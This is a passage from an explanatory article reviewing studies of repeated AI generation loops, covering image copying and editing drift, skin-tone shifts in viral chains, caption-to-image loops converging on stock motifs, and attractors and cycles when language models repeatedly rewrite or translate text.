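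Zhao and colleagues tested real edits instead of copies. They wrote 100 sessions of ten instructions each, mixing small changes to objects with changes to the style or lighting of the whole picture. They used GPT-4o to judge every turn. A session counted as a success only if every edit so far had followed its instruction and stayed consistent with the previous picture. It counted as collapsed once two turns in a row looked degraded.

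| Model | Success through 5 edits | Success through 10 | Collapsed by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 48% | 1% | 69% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| Nano Banana | 66% | 56% | 0% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 100% | 91% | 0% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 43% | 3% | 55% |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 57% | 15% | 61% |
| FLUX.2 Klein (base) | 52% | 12% | 25% |

OpenAI offered GPT-4o's image generator, the model behind the viral chains, to developers as GPT-Image-1. It was among the least stable models in the test, while its successor, GPT-Image-2, was the most stable. The test ran for only ten edits, though, and a model that looks stable after ten may not remain stable over a hundred.

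Nano Banana Pro's perfect record on collapse is hard to reconcile with the noise that Tang and colleagues saw after 5 to 10 copies. The difference may come partly from the task. In Tang and colleagues' editing runs, newly added objects sometimes looked cleaner than the noisy background, so a chain of large edits may refresh much of the picture. GPT-4o, the judge, may also have missed a slow drift because it checked consistency against the previous turn, where each change would be small.

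Automatic scores often miss this kind of damage. Tang and colleagues tried 23 that rate a picture without comparing it to the original, and only two consistently rated the degraded copies as worse. On BRISQUE, where lower is better, one clean picture scored 34.1 and its noisy twentieth copy scored −9.8. In *Agent Banana*, a score for the unedited parts of a picture improved from turn to turn while the picture moved away from the original. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), researchers asked open models five times in a row to make a picture represent a particular country. Reviewers from that country rated the results much lower by the fifth edit, but a standard measure of how well a picture matches its prompt stayed flat or rose slightly.

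Nano Banana Pro was no better at detecting the damage. It produces a written summary of its reasoning with each picture. In Tang and colleagues' copying runs, these summaries first mentioned noise or artifacts after an average of 20 to 37 copies, depending on the picture, although people could see the noise by the tenth copy.

### Why pale faces turned dark

Accumulating errors explain why copies get worse, but not why several viral chains turned white people into dark-skinned figures. Astral Codex Ten proposes that the model has a slight bias towards adding diversity. Critics had faulted companies for image generators that drew only white people, and then for ones that inserted minorities where they made no sense, such as black Vikings. On this account, the companies settled on a mild push towards diversity, which compounds over a long chain. Once the subject is black, the same push can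 only exaggerate the features further. The essay adds that the model may instead have picked up the bias from its training data, without anyone intending it.

If this is right, chains of objects and landscapes should degrade without a similar shift, and models without the push should leave white people white. OpenAI's tests give the explanation some support. For prompts such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", 67% of the people GPT-4o drew were white and 19% were Black, compared with 90% and 0% for the older DALL·E 3. But a chain that returned to GPT-4o's typical outputs would still end with a white person about two times in three. OpenAI also classed 12% of GPT-4o's individuals as having dark skin and 0% as very dark. If a chain regularly ended in very dark, exaggerated figures, the model's usual choice of people couldn't explain that caricature.

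The essay's account also has an internal difficulty. It suggests that companies taught their models to add diversity when a prompt leaves race open, but to keep obviously white people white. A photograph of a pale woman doesn't leave her race open, so a model trained this way should keep her white.

Other models show no general push towards darker skin. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5, a later OpenAI model, to generate 3,200 pictures from prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". With each model, more than 96% of the people were white. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, gave three open models 84 portraits, balanced by race, sex and age, with 20 instructions such as making the person look like a doctor or a cleaner. Skin became lighter in 62 to 71% of the 5,040 results,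 depending on the model. This happened to 72 to 75% of Indian and Black subjects and 44% of white subjects. AI models scored the results, and human raters who checked a sample saw a smaller shift in the same direction.

These were single edits or pictures made from scratch, so they don't show where a chain of copies would end. They also don't rule out a tendency specific to GPT-4o. But if a learned preference about race drove such chains in general, those three open models should more often turn dark faces pale.

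#### A warm tint that builds up

Another explanation starts with colour. In *Fixing OpenAI’s color bias with simple RGB scaling*, the image company Freepik asked GPT-4o to replicate a set of reference pictures and compared the average colours. Red, green and blue all fell slightly, and blue fell the most, so the copies were darker and yellower. Freepik first tried adding fixed amounts back, such as 12 to blue and 5 to red, but this corrected some pictures too much and others too little. Multiplying each colour by a fixed factor worked better, which suggests that the loss is roughly proportional to brightness.

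A pale skin tone might have red at 220 and blue at 170, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If the first copy lowers them by 5 and 12, and each later copy removes the same proportions, then after ten copies red is about 175 and blue about 82, a brownish tan. After 74, red would be about 40 and blue below 1, so the picture would be nearly black. The 74th portrait still showed a clearly visible woman, so the shift must have weakened along the way. Even so, a tint that a viewer might hardly notice in one copy can change apparent skin colour within a dozen.

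The tint may indirectly change people's hair and the shape of their faces, because skin colour tends to occur together with other features in photographs. A model given a face with browner skin may generate features that commonly go with it, and the next copy then starts from the altered face.

If the colour explanation is right, GPT-4o should also turn objects and landscapes yellow or brown, and models with a different tint should change faces differently. Freepik's pictures all shifted the same way, which fits the first prediction. The variety of tints gives the second some support. Nano Banana Pro's copies could turn green, and a Google developer forum user complains in *Consistent color shift/oversaturation in image-to-image with NanoBanana* that both Nano Banana Pro and its successor make skin reddish and blotchy, even when told to change only the clothes.

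Wang and colleagues tried a correction that partly tests how much colour and tone contribute to the drift. After each round, they adjusted the picture's broad colour and tone towards a running average of earlier rounds and left the fine detail alone. After ten rounds, Qwen Image 2.0's average LPIPS distance from the original was 0.62 with the correction and 0.76 without it. Seedream 4.0's was 0.62 either way. Colour and tone therefore seem to account for a fair part of the visible drift in Qwen and little of it in Seedream. The test pictures weren't portraits, so the result can't show whether keeping the colour balance steady would also keep a face the same.

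#### Lost detail and the model's habits

A third possibility is that each copy loses some detail and the model fills the gap with whatever it usually draws. Whatever the subject, eyes should then lose unusual colours, cloth and bark should take on the textures the model draws most often, and each model should drift in its own direction. The simplified eyes and textures that Tang and colleagues saw fit this explanation well, but the grain and scattered dots don't, because those models rarely put such marks in pictures they generate from scratch. The marks look more like errors that accumulate because nothing removes them.

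Faces lose their identity in the same way. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) used face-recognition software to compare each edited portrait with the original, and found that the resemblance faded more slowly with its own model than with GPT-Image-1 or Runway's Gen-4. This is a developer's test of its own product, but the result is consistent with GPT-Image-1's poor result in the longer editing sessions. Once the original identity is lost, the model has to supply a new one. But GPT-4o usually produced a white person, so lost detail alone doesn't predict that most chains will end with dark skin.

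The diversity and colour explanations don't fit the Dwayne Johnson chain well. Johnson has Black and Samoan parents, so the diversity explanation would predict an increasingly exaggerated dark-skinned man, while a steady warm tint would turn the picture brown. The chain instead produced blue lips and bright abstract shapes. Lost detail can explain the abstract ending, because once the picture has no recognisable face, the model has no face to copy. But lost detail could explain almost any ending unless someone first measures what the model tends to draw.

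The tint, which darkens the skin, combined with the model's habit of drawing features to match, seems the most likely explanation for the portraits that did turn dark. Because the tint continues with each copy, the skin can become darker than the model normally draws it. A diversity push in GPT-4o could add to this, but the colour measurements make that explanation less necessary.

### Why the famous chains are poor evidence

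People post the chains that surprise them. If 1,000 users tried the trick and only 5% got a startling result, there would still be 50 startling videos, and almost nobody would share the other 950. According to The Daily Dot's *People are feeding AI the same image 100 times*, a repost of the 74-step portrait on 28 April reached 9.1 million views, and many people began their own chains after seeing it. The article quotes one AI educator who said the change of race was "consistently happening", but gives no count of chains that ended otherwise. It also mentions a user who asked Grok 3, an xAI model, for a replica of a white man and got an Asian man in a single step. The slow build-up of a small bias can't explain a jump that large, and one case doesn't show how often it happens.

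Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their pictures in advance and releasing all the results, but they left out photorealistic faces because distorted ones are disturbing. A fair test of the three explanations would start with portraits of people with many skin tones and run several chains from each. In half of the chains, the experimenters would restore the original colour balance after every copy. If the tint is responsible, faces in the corrected chains should keep their apparent race much longer. If GPT-4o has learned to make people more diverse, pale faces should still turn dark. If lost detail is the main cause, faces of every colour should drift towards the people the model usually draws.

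## What happens when one model draws a picture and another describes it, over and over?

A loop can also use two models, one that draws a picture from a caption and another that describes the picture to make the next caption. Unlike in direct copying, the drawing model never receives the previous picture.

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, ran 700 of these loops for 100 rounds each. Stable Diffusion XL drew the pictures. LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, described each one "in vivid, artistic terms" using at most 50 words.

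To get starting prompts that differed as much as possible, the researchers had a language model write 100 one-sentence scenes, then made 2,000 attempts to replace the least unusual sentence with a more unusual one. A small model turned each sentence into a vector of 384 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings had vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two sentences was one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 0 for the same direction and close to 1 for unrelated sentences. The researchers ran all 100 prompts at seven temperatures between 0.1 and 1.3. Temperature affected only LLaVA's wording, since Stable Diffusion gets its randomness from the noise it starts with.

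### From a peace deal to a red room

One prompt described a Prime Minister studying strategy documents and trying to persuade the public to accept a fragile peace deal while military action loomed. The first picture showed what might be a politician in front of a newspaper. Later pictures showed people reading in a library. The library's architecture then became more elaborate until it was a luxurious room, which was red by the end of the chain.

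Each step makes sense on its own. A peace deal has no visible form, so it probably dropped out of the description straight away. A man with a newspaper suggests reading, which in turn suggests a library. Once a caption focuses on the architecture, the next picture is more likely to show architecture than a politician.

After 100 rounds, the captions were an average distance of 0.85 from their starting prompts at low temperatures and 0.87 at high ones. Two different starting prompts were about 0.90 apart, so a final caption was almost unrelated to its own starting prompt. The distance between consecutive captions levelled off after about 20 rounds, but the captions kept changing, staying about 0.13 apart at low temperatures and 0.22 at high ones.

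### How firm are the twelve motifs?

Many of the final pictures looked alike, and Hintze and colleagues call them "visual elevator music". To count the recurring motifs, they grouped the 700 final captions using k-means clustering, which sorts points into a chosen number of groups around central points. Adding groups always improves the fit, so they looked for the number beyond which another group improved it only a little, which was 12. The motifs included stormy lighthouses, city streets at night, gothic cathedrals, palatial rooms, villages, food, and sport.

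The clustering method gives only a rough count, so the figure of 12 groups is approximate. When Hintze and colleagues clustered the captions from each temperature separately, they found between 14 and 20 groups, which would be impossible if the whole collection contained only 12 distinct ones. They interpret the lower total as a sign that different temperatures lead to the same motifs, and the pictures support that. The motifs also overlap, since five of them are interiors.

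The researchers repeated the experiment with every pairing of four image generators and four captioners, running 40 chains for each of the 16 pairs. The final pictures clustered again, with slight differences between pairs. The choice of captioner explained 13.6% of the variation in how much captions changed from round to round, and the choice of generator 0.2%. These figures may overstate the captioner's importance, because the measure compares captions and some captioners may vary their wording more.

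Hintze and colleagues also let the process run for 1,000 rounds. The picture from round 100 seemed to keep coming back, but occasionally one motif changed into another. They examined these long runs only superficially and did not report how often such changes occurred. A motif that looks permanent after 100 rounds may therefore still change later.

### A loop that kept wandering

In an earlier experiment, the chains did not converge on a common endpoint. Conde, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence*, had GPT-4o describe pictures and DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI image generator, draw new ones from the descriptions. They started from 60 photographs, ten each of people, elephants, toilets, trains, apples and fire hydrants, and continued each chain to generation 39.

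One chain began with a child holding a red frisbee on a beach. The child had disappeared by generation 5. From generation 7, groups of people appeared on the shore under a multicoloured sky, and by generation 10 they wore long cloaks. Generation 19 showed robed figures gathered beneath a glowing mandala, surrounded by planets and galaxies.

The chains didn't settle within 40 generations, and pictures from different chains were no more alike at the end than at the beginning. Some chains kept producing similar pictures for a while. One showed churches from generation 18 to 31, turned futuristic for a single picture, then went back to churches. Conde and colleagues counted a stretch as stable if at least four consecutive changes were smaller than the median, and found 1.73 such stretches per chain, with an average length of 6.2. Tossing a coin 39 times would produce about 1.2 runs of four or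 more heads, with an average length of about five, so the stable stretches were only somewhat more common than chance would produce.

The length of the descriptions may explain part of the disagreement with Hintze and colleagues. GPT-4o could use up to 1,000 tokens, while LLaVA was limited to 50 words, so GPT-4o's descriptions could carry more detail from each picture to the next. Hintze and colleagues acknowledge that the 50-word limit may strengthen convergence. They tried longer descriptions, but found that their distance measure wasn't comparable between short and long texts.

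The two experiments also measured different things. Conde and colleagues checked whether separate chains grew more alike. Hintze and colleagues sorted the final captions into groups, and their main article doesn't report whether those captions were more alike than the starting prompts were. Even if they were, the comparison would need care because the researchers had chosen unusually varied starting prompts, and an ordinary set of captions would look uniform beside them.

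Whether the loop starts from text or a picture might also matter. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) reports that loops started from a short text such as "a happy day" keep gaining new details, while loops started from a picture stay close to it. The frisbee chain, however, started from a photograph and still drifted to planets. If each step receives only the latest output, starting from a picture can help only by making the first caption more detailed, and that advantage should fade.

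### How much meaning survives a round trip?

Single objects often disappear. *Saying the Unsaid* (2025) also paired GPT-4o with DALL-E 3. After five rounds, a lone starting object had vanished or turned into something else in 26.4% of cases, equivalent to a steady loss of 6% per round. In the experiment by Conde and colleagues, the original kind of object was still present in 68% of pictures at generation 10, 50% at generation 20 and 40% at generation 39. The net loss averaged about 4% per round over the first 10 generations and about 2% after that.

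Some objects lasted much longer than others. People, trains and apples appeared in around 80% of the pictures in their own chains across all generations, and fire hydrants in 28%. Toilets appeared in 51%, although the toilet chains changed least from picture to picture. The model often kept the bathroom and left out the toilet.

A *unified model* both draws and describes pictures, so it might lose less than two separate models would. In *The Telephone Game*, Mollah, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested six unified models and one pair of separate models, LLaVA with Stable Diffusion XL. They used 400 captioned pictures and converted between picture and text up to 20 times, or ten round trips. In one example, the prompt asked for a suitcase to the left of a banana. At the fifth conversion, the model drew an unconvincing suitcase and two bananas. The suitcase soon disappeared, and a later caption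 described 14 bananas.

For chains that start from text, their fitted curves have the form

similarity to the original = α·g^(−β),

where g is the number of conversions, α is the similarity after the first one, and β is the rate of loss. Each doubling of g removes the same percentage. For BAGEL, the most stable model, β was 0.054, so a doubling costs about 4% and the similarity after 20 conversions is 85% of its first value. For LLaVA with Stable Diffusion XL, β was 0.137, which means 9% per doubling and 66% left after 20. These are not percentages of meaning, because even unrelated texts have some measured similarity. They do show that much of the loss comes early.

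Mollah and colleagues also used an object detector to check which details survived. Nearly all the models drew a single object correctly at first, but errors soon appeared, and VILA-U struggled to preserve even one object. Positions were much harder to keep, and most models' accuracy on them fell sharply after the first picture. The models also quickly lost exact numbers, so that "three dogs" became "some dogs", and moved colours from one object to another. LLaVA with Stable Diffusion XL kept the main objects fairly well but preserved the scene as a whole poorly.

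Combining both skills in one model didn't guarantee stability. The unified models VILA-U and Janus 1.3B lost more than half of their initial object score within a few conversions. *LatentUMM* (2026) alternated between text and pictures for 1,000 samples and found drift even in models that represent both in a shared internal space. Other tests measure the loss by asking the model questions. In *UniCorn* (2026), which has 1,401 test items, a model draws from a prompt, then answers questions about the prompt's details from its own picture. *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems* (2026) starts from a picture and a question about it. The model describes the picture, redraws it from the description alone, and answers the question using the redrawn version.

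### When the description leaves out who the person is

Lost details matter more when they concern people. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) paired Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a newer LLaVA model. They started with about 15,300 pictures from RAF-DB, a collection of close-up faces labelled by emotion. They also used PHASE, a collection of everyday scenes labelled by emotion and activity, taking about 16,100 pictures for emotions and 13,500 for activities.

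LLaVA had to describe only the emotion or activity, in 50 to 60 words. Nearly all of its descriptions used neutral words such as "person", so they usually left the person's sex, age and skin colour to Stable Diffusion. The large runs lasted one round.

| Starting pictures | Number | Female before | Female after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy faces (RAF-DB) | 5,956 | 59% | 92% |
| Angry faces (RAF-DB) | 687 | 34% | 84% |
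| Happy people (PHASE) | 6,870 | 50% | 77% |
| Angry people (PHASE) | 241 | 14% | 57% |
| Dance and music (PHASE) | 3,085 | 23% | 66% |
| Sports (PHASE) | 3,553 | 9% | 20% |

The figures for anger, sports and happy people in PHASE follow from the study's counts. For happiness in PHASE, the study's text repeats the RAF-DB percentages instead of using those that follow from its counts.

The people in the pictures also became younger. Among happy faces in RAF-DB, the share aged 40 or over fell from 25% to 8%. In the dance and music pictures, the share of younger people rose from 33% to 86%. Changes in skin colour were less consistent. The share of happy faces labelled Black rose from 8% to 20%, for example, while surprised and disgusted faces became almost entirely white.

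Dogan and colleagues measured the size of these shifts with an overlap score that is 1 when the mix of people stays the same. For sex, it was 0.81 in sports, 0.40 in dance and music, and 0.32 for angry faces in RAF-DB. They also used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each starting picture's label matches its replacement's, with 0 meaning no better than chance. After one round, kappa for happy faces in RAF-DB was 0.09 for sex and 0.02 for age, so the original person's age barely predicted the new person's.

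Part of the shift may come from the labels. The datasets supplied the labels for the original pictures, but a LLaVA model labelled the new ones. If the model tends to label people as younger than the original annotators did, there would be an apparent shift even where nothing had changed. Running it on the original photographs would show how large this effect is.

Dogan and colleagues chose a single round because smaller tests seemed to settle quickly. Consecutive descriptions usually had a similarity above 0.8, and consecutive pictures were generally above 0.75 from the second round on. This is weak evidence that the loop had settled, because small changes can add up over many rounds. In Hintze and colleagues' loops, consecutive captions had similarities of 0.78 to 0.87 on the same scale, and some chains still moved between motifs.

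#### What the saliency maps add

The researchers used Grad-CAM to see which parts of a picture influenced LLaVA's choice of a word such as "happiness". Grad-CAM measures how much small changes in the model's internal picture features would change that word's score, and maps the influential areas. The researchers averaged the result over the hair, face, body and background.

For happy faces in RAF-DB, the background received 37% of the activation, the face 32% and the hair 31%, compared with a third each in an even split. For happy people in PHASE, the four regions ranged from 22% to 28%, compared with 25% each in an even split. Dogan and colleagues are concerned that hair contributes at all, since it indicates little about emotion and often differs between men and women.

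The maps can't explain much of the drift, however, because they show what influenced the describer, and its descriptions rarely mentioned sex. The generator must be the main reason the next picture shows a woman, perhaps because words such as "radiant" accompany women more often in its training data. A small test that started from text supports this. The researchers ran five rounds per emotion, beginning with prompts such as "a person feeling happy", and the people in the pictures were again mostly young, female and light-skinned. The loop seems to have returned to the people this generator usually draws for such words.

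### Two halves of one distribution?

In an ideal version of this loop, both models would pick from the same huge collection of captioned pictures. The generator would receive a caption and pick at random among the pictures that have it, and the describer would receive a picture and pick at random among its captions. Alternating these steps is *Gibbs sampling*, a standard way to sample from a *joint distribution* (here, the probability of every pair of picture and caption) by resampling one part at a time while holding the other fixed.

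Suppose that 10% of the pictures in a collection show a politician reading and 90% show people in a library. The library pictures are always captioned "people reading". Half of the politician pictures have that caption too, and the other half are captioned "a politician reading". Of the pictures captioned "people reading", 5.3% show a politician. A chain that starts with a politician picture has a 53% chance of showing a politician after one round, 30% after two and 12% after five. In the long run the chance is 10%, the same as in the collection, so the starting picture no longer matters but the loop hasn't lost any variety. Griffiths and Kalish's chains of sampling learners return to their prior for the same reason.

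Most real generators depart from this ideal by using *guidance*, a setting that makes pictures match their captions more strongly. In an idealised form, guidance takes the chance that each picture would have the given caption and raises it to a power. Hintze and colleagues used the default of 7.5. In the example, a politician picture is half as likely as a library picture to have the caption "people reading", and one half to the power 7.5 is about 1/181. With the same collection and describer, this change reduces the long-run share of politicians from 10% to about 0.1%.

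Nothing ensures, either, that separately trained models are conditionals of the same joint distribution over images and text. Asking LLaVA for "vivid, artistic" descriptions makes a match even less likely, because many captions on the web are plain. Even a unified model can be inconsistent. In a test by Mollah and colleagues, BAGEL correctly said that White was winning in a picture of a chessboard, but when asked to draw a board on which White was winning, it drew a generic one that didn't match.

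The experiments show some of what Gibbs sampling predicts. The influence of the starting point fades, and the pictures keep changing after the average step size levels off. Clusters aren't evidence against Gibbs sampling, because even an ideal loop could stay in one for a long time. A lighthouse picture, for example, usually gets a caption about a lighthouse, which leads to another lighthouse picture.

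Measuring how much variety, if any, the loop loses requires comparing its final spread with the typical spread of pictures. For Hintze and colleagues' loop, one could have Stable Diffusion XL draw thousands of pictures with an empty caption, have LLaVA describe them under the same instruction, and count how many fall into the twelve motifs. Some loss seems likely, because guidance narrows the range of pictures and because web collections contain many product photographs, portraits and screenshots, none of which is among the motifs. But Conde and colleagues' chains grew no more alike, which suggests that such a loss isn't inevitable.

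Hintze and colleagues think the motifs probably reflect training data with too many stock photographs and tourist pictures. Their evidence is that the final images look like stock photography and that the motifs persist across temperatures and models. Elsewhere they give a different explanation, attributing the convergence to "architectural constraints". They didn't vary the training data, but propose doing so in future work. Swapping generators can't show which explanation is right, since all four probably learned from similar web pictures.

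The instruction to LLaVA could also be responsible. A model told to describe every picture in vivid, artistic terms will tend to mention dramatic light and rich decoration, and the generator will then draw them. Testing this by asking LLaVA for a plain description would be much easier than retraining Stable Diffusion XL without lighthouses. If the storms and palaces disappeared, the wording of the request would be a better explanation for them than the training data.

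## What happens to a text that language models keep rewriting?

A language model can rewrite a text without converting it to a picture, so every detail could in principle survive. How much survives depends largely on the instruction. Perez and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 an angry message accusing a former friend of arrogance and of sneering at the writer's service in Vietnam. After fifty rounds of rephrasing, the message was two stiff sentences ending the friendship and giving the reasons. When the model was told to take inspiration from the text instead, round 50 was a short essay on empathy and authentic relationships. When it was told to continue the text, round 50 was a loving farewell to a friend who had died. In that case the model was supposed to return only the new text, so the original insults could disappear after one round.

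### Measuring the pull

The message was one of 20 starting texts, a mix of scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. Perez and colleagues ran each of them five times for 50 rounds, with six models and all three instructions, which makes 1,800 chains. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and two models from the French company Mistral. After every round, software scored the text on four properties:

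- toxicity, from 0 to 1
- positivity, from −1 to 1
- difficulty, in years of schooling a reader would need
- length, in characters

To find out where a property was heading, the researchers compared its value in the starting texts with its value 50 rounds later and fitted a straight line:

final = I + s·initial.

The slope s shows how much of the difference between two starting texts remains at the end. If s is 0.2, two texts that start 1 point apart should end 0.2 points apart. The intercept I is the final value the line predicts for a text that starts at 0.

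Suppose the line for positivity has intercept I = 0.4 and slope s = 0.2. A text that starts at 1.0 should reach 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.6 after 50 rounds. If each further set of 50 rounds follows the same line, the text reaches 0.52, then 0.504, and tends to 0.5. A text that starts at −1.0 goes to 0.2, then 0.44, and also tends to 0.5. This attractor is I/(1 − s) in general, and Perez and colleagues define its strength as 1 − s, here 0.8.

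This is the same formula as for the yellow tint, with 50 rounds treated as one step. If the pull is the same in every round, a slope of 0.2 over 50 rounds means that each round removes about 3% of the remaining distance to the attractor. A reader comparing one rewrite with the next would hardly notice a change that small, even though the strength of 0.8 sounds large.

Attraction was strongest for "continue", weaker for "take inspiration" and weakest for "rephrase". Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties and quickly fell to nearly 0. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them.

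Raising the temperature of the smaller Llama 3 strengthened attraction when the task was to rephrase or take inspiration, but not when it was to continue. Perez and colleagues suggest that randomness makes a restrictive instruction less constraining, whereas "continue" already allows a wide range of outputs. They also compared two models with their base versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. That training moved the attractors towards shorter but more difficult texts. It strengthened the attraction towards low toxicity and weakened the attraction towards a particular level of difficulty.

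A developer who tests only single outputs could choose the wrong model. When the task was to write a new text inspired by the previous one, Mistral's smaller model produced less toxic text than the smaller Llama 3 in the first round, but after nine rounds Llama's texts were much less toxic than Mistral's.

### What a straight line hides

All 72 combinations of model, instruction and property had a slope between −1 and 1, so the formula gave an attractor every time. This is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because the researchers chose starting texts that covered the range of each property. The slope could reach 1 only if the final texts were spread at least as widely as the starting texts, and toxicity and positivity can't go beyond the ends of their scales. A slope below 1 was therefore likely in advance, and the size of the slope is more informative than the existence of an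 attractor.

The formula also assumes a single attractor. If half the chains end at a positivity of 0.8 and half at −0.8, regardless of the starting text, the best-fitting line is flat at 0. The method then gives an attractor at 0 with the maximum strength of 1, though no text ends near 0. If instead positive texts end at 0.6 and negative ones at −0.6, with starting values spread evenly from −1 to 1, there are two attractors, each with its own basin. But the fitted slope is 0.9, so the method gives one very weak attractor at 0.

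Something like this happened with both sizes of Llama 3, whose positivity scores gathered around two separate values, while the other models' scores had one peak. The formula's single position for Llama 3 is therefore an average of two groups of texts and may describe few actual texts. Perez and colleagues checked their method by predicting round 50 from the first ten rounds, and judged by eye that the predictions were good. This supports the fitted lines, but a line that predicts the average well can still miss the two peaks.

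### Two wordings that alternate

A text's positivity score can settle while its sentences keep changing. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the wording itself by having eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. In one chain of paraphrases, the US Senate's filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8, and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9. Across the models, each paraphrase tended to resemble the version from two rounds earlier more than the version from the previous round.

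The periodicity score is 1 minus the average edit distance between versions two rounds apart. Edit distance is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, as a share of the longer text. Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, Llama-3-8B 0.72, GPT-4o 0.81 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A high score alone doesn't prove a cycle, because a text that had stopped changing would score 1. The evidence for a cycle is that versions two rounds apart are more alike than neighbouring versions. With one elaborate prompt, versions two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average, whereas a direct paraphrase differs from its source by 0.68.

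The paraphrases also became more predictable to the models. Wang and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is 1 when a model is certain of every token and 2 when each token is as uncertain as a coin toss. The perplexity of each paraphrase given the text it came from fell over the rounds, and so did the perplexity of that text given the paraphrase, until the two were about equal.

Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to the reversibility of paraphrasing. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. The model is instructed to paraphrase, so it must change A, and it produces the most probable rewording. If that is B, and the most probable rewording of B is A, the loop alternates between them. A further experiment supports this explanation. When the prompt also included the previous version and asked for something different from both, the cycle lengthened from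 two steps to three.

They found high scores on other tasks they call reversible, including 0.87 for translating back and forth and 0.86 for polishing. Translation fits the explanation, but polishing fits less well because polishing a text again doesn't restore the rough version. Its high score may partly come from texts that had nearly stopped changing.

The cycle was hard to break. It survived random switching among four prompts and among four models. A higher temperature made successive versions differ more, but they still alternated, and raising it further produced nonsense. The elaborate prompt, which demanded more variety in grammar, lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67. The researchers also altered 5% of the text after every round:

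| Change made after each round | Periodicity score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting words at random | 0.66 |
| Swapping words | 0.62 |

Replacing words with synonyms made little difference, probably because the models were already mostly swapping synonyms. Changing the word order gave the next paraphrase a different structure to start from.

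In each round of the experiment, the software generated ten candidates and kept the most probable, which favours cycles. This makes the loop behave much like Griffiths and Kalish's maximising learners. Choosing among the candidates at random weakened the cycle, and Wang and colleagues recommend this because the text loses little meaning.

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the two ways of choosing tokens. When four models always took the most probable token, their chains usually reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few steps. For example, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Some repetition is inevitable, because if the same input always gives the same output, a chain must repeat forever once any sentence returns, but the repetition usually began surprisingly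 soon.

At a sampling temperature of 0.7, most chains of rewrites kept producing new sentences. Geng and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 rounds on 450 opening sentences from book summaries, film scripts and news. Between rounds 451 and 500, 66 to 76% of the chains, depending on the type of text, still produced at least one sentence new to that chain. Only 5 to 11% had narrowed to three sentences or fewer.

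The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Geng and colleagues count a sentence as new if even a single comma differs, while the periodicity score allows small differences. A sampled chain could alternate between two sets of similar wordings for hundreds of rounds without ever repeating a sentence exactly.

### When the model may leave the text alone

If reversibility explains the cycle, the cycle should disappear when the instruction doesn't demand a change. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a case with a much newer model, GPT-5.5. The model was asked to improve the clarity and style of 50 abstracts from a machine learning conference, ten times in a row, while preserving every claim and number.

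At temperature 0, all 50 abstracts reached a version that the next round left exactly as it was, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, 94% did so, after an average of 4.7 rounds. The average size of the edits at the default temperature followed the curve

0.0585·e^(−0.923t) + 0.007,

where t is the number of rounds. The part above the floor shrinks by about 60% each round, and the floor of 0.7% consists of small changes such as punctuation and hyphens.

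A text could go through one round unchanged and still change in a later one. At the default temperature, 44% of the abstracts changed in the tenth round, so some must have started changing again after an unchanged round. A few did so even at temperature 0, perhaps because of rounding differences on busy servers.

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash compared versions of ten of the abstracts, preferred the final one every time, and gave it full marks for technical accuracy. But a language model may overlook a small change of meaning that matters to a specialist. The abstracts were also short and already well edited, so the first revision changed only about 6% of the characters at temperature 0.

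### Translation there and back

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, used small models from Meta and Mistral to translate 450 English passages of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. They used six languages. One news story began with a lorry driver fined after a load of slabs fell off his lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. When the story went through Thai, the driver had disappeared by round 10 and a bus received the fine, now in dollars. By round 50 the bus received $50,000 in compensation, and there had been an explosion. By round 100 the compensation went to a small car.

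Each step looks like a plausible slip. A fine and a compensation payment are both sums of money that follow an accident, and once the text says "compensation", nothing in it would lead a later round to restore the fine.

To measure the damage, the researchers split each version into single claims and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them against the original. French did the least harm and Thai the most. For news stories, the score changed per round by an average of −0.004 through French and −0.018 through Thai with the Llama model, and by −0.007 and −0.038 with Mistral's. These averages rank the languages, but the score can't have fallen by the same amount every round, because losing 0.038 each time would use up the entire scale in about 26 rounds. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that Thai did worse because the models had seen less of it in training.

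Chains that went through several languages lost almost all their accuracy within 10 rounds. With French, Thai, Chinese and German in every round, only about 5% of the claims were still accurate after 10 rounds and 4% after 100. With just French and Thai, the figures were 6% and 4%. The researchers conclude that more languages speed up the loss. But the loss per translation may be no greater with four foreign languages than with two, because each round has five translations instead of three, which makes 50 instead of 30 after 10 rounds.

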